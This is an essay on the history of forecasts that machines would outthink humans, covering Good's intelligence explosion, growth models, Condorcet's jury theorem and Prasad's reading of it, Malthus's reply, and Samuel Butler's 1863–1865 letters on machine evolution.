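# Early forecasts that machines would outthink humans, from Condorcet to the 2009 AAAI panel

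## What it means to forecast that machines would outthink humans

Early forecasts of machine intelligence form a small, scattered literature. Between 1795 and 2009, philosophers, novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists argued that intelligence can improve itself, and most of them expected machines to become more intelligent than people. The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known statement of this view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Later writers usually call this superintelligence. Good expected ultraintelligent machines, once they existed, to design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people, and the machine it designed would be better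 still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

### Four claims

Discussions of the subject often run four claims together:

- Machines will match human thought. This claim needs a stated field. A program can be a human-level machine in chess, about as capable there as a person, and useless at everything else.
- Machines will exceed human thought, in one field or in all of them.
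- Improvement will speed itself up, because each gain makes the next one come sooner.
- People will lose control, meaning that they can no longer correct, stop or direct the machines they built.

A machine that exceeds people has also matched them, but otherwise any of these claims can be true without the others. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes machines overtaking people without acceleration. Human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount every year and eventually passes it. People notice little of this progress while machines are far below them and much more once machines pass through the narrow range of human ability, so steady progress looks sudden.

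Progress can also accelerate without thinking machines. The oldest text in this literature, Condorcet's *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* (1796), is the English translation of a chapter first printed in French in 1795. In it, Condorcet argued that discoveries yield better methods and instruments, which speed up further discovery even if the natural powers of the human mind stay the same. People could also lose control of machines without an intelligence explosion. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it in time.

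Good himself tied the explosion to control. His sentence about "the last invention that man need ever make" ends with the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the whole sentence. Sandberg cuts it off before the proviso, as does the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, so their quotations don't show that Good had raised the problem.

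Chalmers states the other claims more carefully than earlier writers did. He splits Good's reasoning into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after; and AI far beyond that will follow soon after again. "Far beyond" means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Splitting the argument this way lets an opponent say which premise is wrong. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose rejected the first, denying that any computing machine could reproduce human thought. John Searle held that even a perfect imitation of the brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. A deeper objection is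 that all three premises treat intelligence as a quantity that can be compared across systems. Chalmers assumes this for simplicity and admits that someone might reject it.

### How a loop can run away

The claim about speeding up depends on a self-improvement loop, a process whose output increases the rate at which it produces more. The output may be knowledge, machines or computing power. A savings account is a modest example, because the interest adds to the balance and then earns interest itself.

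Loops of this kind can grow in very different ways. Suppose a research programme's capacity doubles every 4 years. It reaches 4 times its starting level after 8 years and 1,024 times after 40. This is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. Capacity grows without end but is finite on every date. Now suppose the first doubling takes 4 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings finish at years 4, 6, 7, 7½ and so on. Since 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 8, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 8. This is hyperbolic growth. After *t* years, capacity is 8/(8 − *t*) times its starting level, which is 2 at year 4, 4 at year 6, and undefined at year 8, where the formula divides by zero. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) derived a date of this sort from his own equations and called it the infinity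 point.

Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that explains why doublings in computing speed might get shorter. Suppose speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and machines as capable as human designers take over that work. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one year and the following two in six months. The intervals keep halving, and together they add up to four years. The argument assumes that thinking time is the only limit on how fast design proceeds. If the designers must also wait for a factory or an experiment, and those do not speed up, the doubling time stops shrinking. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

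Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee infinite capacity either. If successive doublings take 4 years, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, their total time has no upper limit, so capacity remains finite at every date. Sandberg reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured this middle kind of growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil did not propose faster growth, partly because he found infinite information unlikely.

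A single equation covers the main cases:

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ

Here *X* is the stock of knowledge, *g* is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential. With φ equal to 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the example above. With any φ above 1, *X* becomes infinite at a finite date, but that date can be distant. If φ is 1.1 and the first doubling takes 4 years, it is about 60 years off. With φ below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. This happens when a loop has strong enough diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is about the value of φ, which few of the early authors had any way to measure.

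Some economists have ruled out values above 1 from the start, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty. A model can describe the present well even if it doesn't hold forever, and physicists still use theories of gravity whose equations contain infinities, which mark where the theories stop applying. Chalmers makes a similar point about energy. Physical limits rule out a literal infinity, but human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so a loop could make machines far more intelligent than people before it levelled off.

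Both replies are sound, but they do not show that a loop will run that far. World population is a cautionary example. Several researchers fitted it to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity on a definite date. The curve matched the historical figures well, but since about 1970 population has fallen below it.

### What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" have meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, like year 8 in the example. The mathematician John von Neumann brought the word into discussions of technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind.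 For Vinge, who first used the word in print in a 1983 magazine column, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, the point where existing models of the future fail.

Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the word "singularity" another meaning, based on smooth curves of technological growth that can be extended to a date. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted the resulting confusion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon, and the intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe life in 2099 contradicts Vinge's view that nobody can predict what such minds would do. It also contradicts the view of Good's followers that progress would depart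 from the old trend once machines did the research.

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity". One is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is close to the opposite of a runaway. Chalmers distinguishes three senses by strictness. In the loose sense, rapid change has unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he treats as the core, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. For most of the literature, the safest meaning to assume is the broad one, a point after which change is too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as we know them.

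The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has broadened in the same way. Good meant intelligent machines that design more intelligent machines. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Mahendra Prasad (2019) applies the phrase to any radical change in humanity that comes from accelerating knowledge and technology. By that definition, an eighteenth-century author can be the first to forecast an intelligence explosion even if his forecast includes no thinking machines. In *Back to the Future*, Prasad counts a change as an intelligence explosion only if a large number of beliefs become much more probable in a short time. Disputes over who had the idea first are often about which of these definitions to use.

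### Forecasts, arguments and stories

The texts also differ in what would count against them. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event, so readers can check it later if the forecaster specified the event. Vinge noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, so he named calendar years. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Probabilities are harder to score. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. No such machine existed by 2001, which counts against his judgement but does not refute it, because someone who gives events a 55 per cent chance should expect nearly half of them not to happen.

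It also matters which event a forecast dates. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when computer hardware would have roughly the processing capacity attributed to a human brain. Such a forecast can come true even if nobody has written the software to make that hardware intelligent. Vinge allowed for this outcome, in which computers become very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle.

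A conditional argument, of the form "if this happens, that will follow", has no date, so a missed deadline does not refute it. Good's 1959 report, which the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes, contains a forecast and a conditional argument almost side by side. He guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within the century at all, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. He then argued that a good enough machine could start designing a better one. The guess had failed once 1989 passed, but this did not refute the argument, because no machine had yet met its condition. Testing the argument means asking whether a good enough machine can be built, whether it could design a better one, and whether improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them.

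Arguments of this form can easily be made unfalsifiable. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each of his premises, and if a defeater were anything that prevented the outcome, no evidence could count against his argument. He therefore restricts the term to things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Under that definition, a nuclear war would not refute his argument, but steeply diminishing returns would.

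Fiction needs different questions again. John W. Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" (1932) is an early depiction of machines that build better machines, but Campbell was not telling his readers that this would happen. One can ask whether the story actually describes the mechanism and whether the mechanism is coherent. A later resemblance between the story and the world does not make its author a forecaster. Some texts are hard to classify, such as Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper piece, which calls for the destruction of every machine, because it is unclear how seriously he meant it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, can include it in one timeline with plays, novels and scientific lectures because he is tracing when ideas first appeared, and the kind of text hardly matters for that purpose.

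Alan Turing, whose papers of 1950 and 1951 brought the subject into computer science, wrote that conjectures do no harm and may suggest useful research, so long as writers keep them apart from proved facts. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the passage. Some people in the table below did not keep the two apart. In the last entry, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reviewed other people's claims.

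| Author | Year | Type of text | What improves what | Claims | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 1795 | Philosophical history | Knowledge improves teaching and methods, which speed discovery | Speed-up, in human minds only | None |
| Butler | 1863 | Newspaper piece | People keep improving machines | Exceed, lose control | "In the course of ages" |
| Čapek | 1921 | Play | People improve robots | Lose control | None |
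| Campbell | 1932 | Short story | Machines build better machines | Exceed, speed-up | None |
| Von Neumann | 1948–49 | Lectures | Automata build more complex automata | Speed-up, in complexity | None |
| Turing | 1950–51 | Article, talk | Machines learn from experience | Match, exceed, lose control | About 2000, for a short conversation test |
| Wiener | 1960 | Article | Machines learn from experience | Exceed in some tasks, lose control | None |
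| Good | 1959, 1965 | Report, article | Machines design better machines | Exceed, speed-up, control as a condition | About 1972–1989; later, before 2001 |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Article | Machine researchers improve computers, which supply more machine researchers | Exceed, speed-up | Intervals between milestones |
| Moravec | 1988 | Book | Cheaper computing leads to machines that improve themselves | Exceed, speed-up, lose control | By 2010, for supercomputer hardware |
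| Vinge | 1993 | Symposium paper | Superhuman minds create better minds | Exceed, speed-up, lose control | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Book | Each technology speeds up the next | Exceed, speed-up | Human level by about 2029; singularity in 2045 |
| AAAI panel | 2008–09 | Expert review | Reviewed others' claims | Sceptical of an explosion and of large-scale loss of control | None |

"Exceed" in the table includes "match". No entry before 1950 gives a year for when this would happen, but most entries after 1980 do, because forecasters by then had decades of computing data to extrapolate. The fear of losing control is much older than the idea of machines designing better machines. Butler wrote 69 years before Campbell and 96 years before Good's first report.

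## Condorcet's account of minds that improve one another, 1785–1795

Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794) was a French mathematician, secretary of the Academy of Sciences and a politician of the Revolution. He gave the earliest account of a self-improvement loop in this literature. In his account, only people and their tools improve. The last chapter, or "tenth epoch", of his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795) argues that scientific discoveries improve teaching, that better teaching produces more scientists and makes them more capable, and that these scientists make further discoveries sooner. In 1785, he had published a theorem about majority votes that Mahendra Prasad now presents as the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion.

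### The *Sketch*

Condorcet wrote the *Sketch* in hiding. In 1793 he attacked the constitution that the Jacobins had drafted to replace his own, and the National Convention, then France's parliament, ordered his arrest. A Madame Vernet sheltered him for nine months, until he left because he thought he was putting her in danger (Lukes and Urbinati, 2012, *Editors' Introduction*). He was dressed as a peasant when the authorities caught him, and by the next day he was dead in his cell.

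Condorcet had hardly any books to hand, and he called the text a "prospectus" for a much larger work that would supply the proofs. Only fragments and notes of that work exist, so nobody can say how fast he thought knowledge would grow or how he would have tried to demonstrate it.

Nine of the ten epochs are history, from the first tribes to the French Republic, and the tenth is about the future. Condorcet's mentor Turgot, later a finance minister, had already told an audience at the Sorbonne in 1750 that the human race always advances, however slowly, towards greater perfection. Turgot credited this to individual geniuses scattered evenly through history, and expected benevolent monarchs to spread the results. Condorcet relied on public education instead, which allows progress to feed on itself because the number of educated people depends on what earlier generations learned and how well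 they taught it. Geniuses who turn up at a constant rate would not create this loop, since their number does not depend on what earlier geniuses discovered.

### How science and teaching speed each other up

In the first half of the loop, science improves teaching. As facts accumulate, scientists group them under more general facts, find shorter proofs and invent better notation. Ordinary students can then learn truths that only the most attentive minds could follow when they were new. For example, Condorcet wrote that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had known.

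Condorcet thought that better teaching would in turn advance science. Students would master what was already known sooner, leaving them more time for discovery, and more of them would get that far. He estimated that, even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty people with natural talent received the instruction needed to develop it. He thought extra inquirers would help most in mineralogy, botany, zoology and the study of weather, which need many observations over a wide territory. They would also help in sciences that depend on solitary thought, because people of modest ability can make the small improvements that great inventors leave undone. The resulting discoveries would improve teaching again. Condorcet wrote of "this reciprocal influence, the action of which is incessantly increased", and ranked it among the most powerful causes of human improvement.

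Condorcet was answering the natural objection that progress must eventually stop because a person can learn only so much in a lifetime. As knowledge grew, each generation would have to spend longer catching up before it could add anything, until catching up took all its effort. He replied that knowledge becomes more compact as it grows, so the same mind can take in more of it with the same effort.

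The example of Newton supports this for one science over about a century, but it doesn't show that compression always keeps pace with discovery. Mathematics is also a favourable case, since one general theorem can replace hundreds of particular results. Condorcet said that the observation applied to the other sciences only "with certain restrictions".

The passage also leaves open what kind of growth Condorcet expected. In the equation d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, any value of φ above 0 makes discovery speed up as knowledge accumulates. If φ is ½, the number of discoveries per year keeps rising, but each doubling of knowledge takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. An influence that is "incessantly increased" could describe either this slower growth or hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

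By Condorcet's figure of one in fifty, schools that reached every talented person would increase the number of trained inquirers about fiftyfold. That gain is very large, but it is fewer than six doublings and can happen only once. After that, only a growing population could supply more inquirers, and Condorcet accepted that the food supply might one day limit population. He expected that people would by then choose to have fewer children, because they would understand that their duty was to give happiness and not merely existence. In the long run, then, his loop can continue only through better methods, so it depends on his claim about compression.

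### Instruments, bodies and minds

Condorcet describes no thinking machines in the tenth epoch. He mentions "instruments, machines, looms" that will add to people's skill, make their work more precise and reduce the time it takes. He also uses "machines" figuratively for the mathematics of probability, writing that without it the social sciences would lack machines accurate enough to reach the bottom of the well where truth keeps its wealth.

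Condorcet came closer to the subject when he described tools that do part of the work of reasoning. One was a set of "technical methods", by which he meant tables and charts that arrange many facts so that a reader sees their connections at a glance. Another was a universal language of science. Its signs would work like those of algebra, students would learn them along with the science itself, and they would make error "almost impossible". An earlier chapter of his *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* (the title in Jonathan Bennett's translation) gives logarithms as an existing example. By shortening the work, they made it possible to finish calculations so long and complicated that people had lacked the time, and perhaps the ability, to complete them.

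In each of these cases, a person still does the thinking, with no more mental power than before. Condorcet waited until the last pages of the chapter to ask whether the mind itself could improve. He started with the body, arguing that better medicine, food and housing, together with an end to extreme poverty and extreme wealth, would lengthen life. People would not become immortal, but the average lifespan would keep rising with no limit that anyone could name. He then turned to heredity, reasoning that since breeders improve domestic animals by selection and human parents pass on their features and build, parents might also pass on the part of the body on which intelligence depends. He thought education probably changes this part of the body as well as the abilities that depend on it.

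If children inherited the effects of their parents' schooling, there would be a second loop. Educated parents would have children with better brains, who would gain more from education and pass on still more. This is the only passage in the *Sketch* that describes rising intelligence as well as rising knowledge, and it is the closest the book comes to Good's later argument about machines that design better machines. It is also the weakest part of the book, because genetics has not borne out that kind of inheritance. Condorcet phrased most of the passage as questions and called the answers conjectures.

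### The jury theorem of 1785

The mathematics comes from a different book, Condorcet's 1785 essay on applying probability to majority decisions. Suppose that a group must decide whether a statement is true or false. Condorcet assumed that each member is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is above ½, that each member votes honestly, and that the members' chances of being right are independent, so that one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. For an odd number *n* of members, the probability that the majority is right is

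*P* = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* members are right, and the fraction in square brackets counts the different sets of *k* members who could be the ones who are right.

Three judges who are each right 60% of the time make a short example. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is a little better than one judge alone. Larger groups do much better:

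| Number of judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 60% | Each right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 52% | 65% | 78% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% | 92% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share of correct results settles near *p*. Since *p* is above ½, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

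In the 40% column, by contrast, each member is more often wrong than right, so a larger group is more reliably wrong. A group of 101 such judges reaches the correct verdict about one time in fifty. Condorcet saw this as a reason to educate voters before trusting their majorities. Prasad connects some of Condorcet's other proposals with the same assumptions. For example, Condorcet wanted people to vote by post because large meetings encouraged factions whose members stopped judging for themselves.

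### Is the theorem a model of an intelligence explosion?

Prasad says that it is, and that Condorcet was the first to produce one. He calls the approach of *P* towards 1 "Condorcet's singularity" and describes it as part of a feedback loop. A more accurate majority adopts better teaching, which raises *p*. It also adopts better technology, which improves health and raises *n*. Both changes make the next majority more accurate. If a shortage of resources stops the population from growing, increases in *p* can keep the process going.

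The theorem on its own does not describe an explosion. With judges who are right 60% of the time, going from 1 judge to 11 adds about 15 percentage points to the majority's chance of being right, and going from 11 to 101 adds about 23. Any number of further judges could add only 2 more. The progress looks better when measured by errors, since a majority of 101 is wrong about once in 50 decisions and a majority of 201 about once in 500. But this is growing confidence in the answer to a single question. Prasad notes in his earlier *Back to the Future* that a technological singularity need not involve an infinite quantity, but the quantity in Condorcet's formula has a ceiling and rises more slowly as it approaches it.

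The formula also applies only to a true-or-false statement that somebody has already formulated. A vote can help a scientific academy decide whether a proposed proof is sound, but it cannot supply the proof. Most of the progress described in the *Sketch* consists of new instruments, methods and general laws, and the formula has no term for any of them.

Condorcet also knew that majority preferences can conflict when there are more than two options. If a third of the voters rank *x* above *y* above *z*, another third rank *y* above *z* above *x*, and the rest rank *z* above *x* above *y*, then two-thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*. If each majority were evidence of the truth, *x* would be more likely to be true than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *x*, which is impossible. Prasad suggests that this puzzle, now called Condorcet's paradox,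 may be one reason the theorem is absent from the *Sketch*. He adds that later scholars have found ways around it.

The assumption that judges err independently is a more serious problem, because it fails in ordinary life. Judges who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses and rely on the same concepts and methods, so they tend to go wrong together when the shared evidence is misleading. If the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, each judge might be right 70% of the time in those cases, but only 30% of the time in the tenth, when a convincing witness lies. Each judge is then right 66% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 judges would be right in more than 99.9% of cases. The actual figure is about 90%, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong in the tenth case. Adding more judges cannot raise it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia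 of Philosophy calls the idea that very large groups are infallible "untenable" for this reason, but defends the more modest conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

In the loop that Prasad describes, teaching raises *p* by giving everyone similar facts, concepts and methods, and a universal scientific language would do this even more thoroughly. People taught this way are right more often, but they are also likely to share any error in what they were taught. Teaching therefore weakens the assumption of independent judgment that makes a large group so accurate. Condorcet wanted schools to teach people to correct their laws and not merely admire them, which would help but would not remove the effect of shared textbooks.

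Prasad's reading is strongest on the feedback itself. Condorcet described knowledge improving instruction and health, and he proved that groups judge better as their members become more competent and more numerous. Lukes and Urbinati also link the theorem to his educational programme, since both rest on the idea that knowledge is more reliable when more people take part in producing it. It is reasonable to think Condorcet saw a connection between the theorem and his account of progress, although he did not make it in the *Sketch*. Prasad suggests he left it out because he was writing for a general audience, under threat of death, and meant to fill in the details later.

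Prasad has also shown what a joined version would look like. In his model, a fixed group votes on one statement after another and learns from each result. When the majority is right, every member's accuracy *p* is multiplied by a factor *q* greater than 1. When it is wrong, *p* is divided by *q*, and after a tie *p* stays the same.

With 11 voters and *q* set at 1.1, one vote raises each voter's expected accuracy from 60% to about 63%, from 70% to about 76%, or from 80% to about 88%. The gains grow from 3 points to 6 to 8, so improvement speeds up over this range. Part of the increase comes from the rule, since multiplying by a fixed factor adds more to a larger number. The rest comes from feedback, because a more accurate group is right more often and so has more chances to learn. The gains must later shrink, since voters who are right 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points. Accuracy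 therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest in the middle and flattening at the end. That flattening alone should not disqualify a model of an intelligence explosion, because any real process would level off somewhere.

The speed-up, however, comes from the learning rule, which Prasad added. Condorcet's theorem supplies only the probability that the majority is right. Prasad's main result is also too strong as he states it. He concludes that expected accuracy approaches certainty as the votes continue, provided that each voter starts above ½ and that *q* always stays above 1 and below certain upper limits. But those conditions allow the gain from each vote to shrink so quickly that accuracy never gets close to certainty. Suppose that *q* is 1.01 for the first vote, 1.001 for the second, 1.0001 for the third, and so on. Every factor is above 1, but voters who start at 60% never reach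 61%, even if every majority is right. Whether gains shrink this quickly in practice is an empirical question, and neither Condorcet nor Prasad had evidence to settle it.

Prasad calls his model crude and its assumptions "highly unlikely in the empirical world", and he accepts that the *Sketch* has no quantitative model of accelerating growth. His historical claim should therefore be narrower. Condorcet described in words how knowledge could speed up its own growth, and he proved a theorem about how well groups judge. Prasad's own 2017 model is the first to combine the two mathematically.

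### Malthus's reply

The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus answered the *Sketch* within three years, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). The essay is famous for arguing that population presses against the food supply, but the chapter most relevant to self-improvement makes a logical objection to Condorcet's last and most speculative claim, that the human body and lifespan can improve indefinitely. Prasad instead summarises Malthus as objecting that past growth in knowledge does not guarantee future growth.

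Malthus first argued that the evidence did not support Condorcet. Average lifespans vary with climate, diet and habits, but he saw no sign that the natural span of human life had lengthened since records began. He then attacked Condorcet's reasoning, which he took to be that life has no limit because nobody can say exactly where the limit lies.

Malthus used sheep breeding as his counterexample. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep, who wanted small heads and small legs, had a maxim that one can breed to any degree of fineness. They based it on another maxim, that some offspring have the desired qualities to a greater degree than their parents. Malthus argued that if this held without limit, the heads and legs would eventually shrink to nothing. Since that is absurd, there must be a limit, even though nobody can say exactly where it is. He could still name a size beyond that limit, because the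 sheep would never have heads and legs as small as a rat's, however long the breeding went on. Similarly, no gardener can claim to have seen the finest possible carnation, but everyone can be sure that no carnation will grow to the size of a large cabbage. Malthus concluded that an undefined limit is very different from no limit.

The distinction is sound and applies to any forecast that extends a trend without accounting for what might stop it. Condorcet could still have given two good answers.

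Condorcet had himself drawn a distinction similar to Malthus's. In the *Sketch* he gave "indefinite" two meanings. A quantity may keep rising towards a ceiling that it never passes, as when average life goes from 40 years to 60, then 70, then 75, each time covering half the remaining distance to 80. Or it may eventually pass any given number, as it would if average life gained one year every century. Condorcet wrote that nobody yet knew which meaning applied to human improvement. Malthus reported both meanings but left the ceiling out of his summary of the first. With the ceiling restored, Malthus's example of sheep bred for short legs no longer refutes Condorcet, because their legs could get slightly shorter in every generation for ever and still remain longer than a rat's.

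English readers could easily miss how cautious Condorcet's claim was. Human perfectibility is "absolutely infinite" in the introduction to the 1802 translation, *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, but "truly indefinite" in the 1955 translation, *Progress of the Human Mind*. In *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, Baker (2004) adds that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in current English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and he usually prefers words such as "betterment".

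Condorcet could also answer that sheep and carnations are the wrong comparison for his main argument. Malthus considered the objection that a carnation as big as a cabbage would break its stalk, and he agreed, but he noted that many other materials of the same size could hold such a weight. The limit therefore comes from the carnation's stalk, not from stalks in general. Condorcet's loop between science and teaching changes the support by giving people better notation, tables and instruments while their brains stay the same. Malthus did not attack this part of the *Sketch*. He contrasted speculation about the body with subjects in which progress had been "marked, certain, and acknowledged", and he praised the rapid recent advances of science.

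Malthus's argument also applies to Condorcet's account of minds that improve one another. Mathematicians had made their subject easier to learn for a century, but this does not prove that they can do so without limit, just as breeding smaller sheep for a few generations does not prove that sheep can shrink to nothing. Condorcet could only reply that he had claimed less. If improvement may be approaching a ceiling of unknown height, "indefinite" progress commits him to no particular level of knowledge or length of life. His introduction does contain one firm prediction, though not about acceleration. He wrote that progress may be faster or slower at different times, but will never go backwards so long as the earth keeps its place in the universe and no general catastrophe changes the conditions of human life.

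## Machines that breed and design machines, from Butler in 1863 to Campbell in 1932

Malthus had argued that breeders cannot shrink a sheep's legs forever, even though nobody can say where the limit lies. In late 1862 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed an anonymous dialogue about Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which explained how natural selection changes living things over many generations. The speaker who defends Darwin puts the burden of proof on his opponents, who must show that variation has a limit and that Darwin has overstepped it before they may reject the theory. The author was Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep. The dialogue survives in *Canterbury Pieces*, a later collection of his journalism. Six months after the dialogue appeared, Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines.

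The idea of machines that make machines was older. In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler promised a world without work, in which a few simple machines would cast in moulds everything people needed, including more machines. He based his budget on a tenfold increase every year. At that rate one machine would become a million in six years, but the machines would not improve. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, date the idea of machines that both reproduce and evolve to the 1860s. That paper does not mention Etzler, who appears only in the *Afterword* (2024) to their later book on the subject.

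Darwin's theory explained how a stock of copies improves when the copies differ slightly and the better ones leave more copies of their own. His friend the American botanist Asa Gray drew the comparison with technology in 1860. Boat owners try a new rig or rudder, keep what works and let the old boats rot, until one early boat has given rise to skiffs, scows and sloops. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, they would pass on these variations as cattle do. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, identifies this as perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology. Gray used boats to explain animals, whereas Butler was interested in the machines themselves.

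### Butler's letter of 1863

"Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in *The Press*, the same Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace all animals back to one ancestor, and marvelled at its progress from there to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. As an example of variation, he gave the watch, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought watches might one day replace clocks and leave them as extinct as the early saurians.

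Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. People copy and improve useful machines, and useless ones disappear. He also saw that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves. James Watt's steam engine, for instance, already controlled its own valve. Butler expected this self-regulation to become for machines what intellect had been for people. He wrote that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race, with less power and self-control than the machines.

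Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, and thought people would probably live better than before. He reasoned that people look after their livestock because they could hardly live without it, and that machines would likewise need people to fuel them, repair them and build their young. But he admitted that machines could eventually reproduce without human help, and that people would work towards this because it was in their interest. Machines that could do so would no longer have the reason he gave for treating people kindly.

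Although he thought that day very remote, Butler ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He wrote that if readers replied that this was impossible, they had proved that their servitude had already begun. That does not follow, because people can depend on machines and still control them. Victorian Britain could not have given up all its machines at once, any more than it could have given up wheat, but its engineers could still stop, repair or redesign any engine in the country.

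### Butler's changes of mind, 1865–1872

Butler was back in England when *The Press* published his second letter about machines, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken meditation"), on 29 July 1865. In it he rejected the view in his own first letter, which he attributed to "a previous correspondent". He now thought that machines were extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as living things that would triumph over humanity. He gave the examples of a man's memory, which "goes in a pocket-book", an umbrella, which is an organ for protecting his clothes or his lungs, and a railway train, which is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

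In this letter Butler describes a feedback loop that is missing from the first. He supposed that an ape carrying a stick grew used to walking upright, and then found that the stick also worked as a weapon and a lever. Handling more things enlarged its mind, which led to the invention of more tools, which Butler counted as limbs. Each generation grew up among the tools of the last, so that people became "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". He concluded that people's physical powers changed more with every century, and that without tools people would long ago have seemed to reach their limit, like ants and bees.

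Condorcet had already argued that instruments help people make discoveries. Butler added that tools also change the people who use them. His evidence was poor, since he relied on a contemptuous comparison of Aboriginal Australian and Chinese societies with industrial England. But the limb theory raises the question of who owns the machines, an issue of control that the first letter had left out. Butler called the Rothschilds, a banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen, because they could set more limbs in motion than anyone else.

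Four weeks before the limb letter appeared, a London paper called *The Reasoner* had printed Butler's "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his 1863 letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that Butler wrote the limb letter first, although it came out second. He therefore published two incompatible theories in the same month, and the order of publication doesn't show which he preferred.

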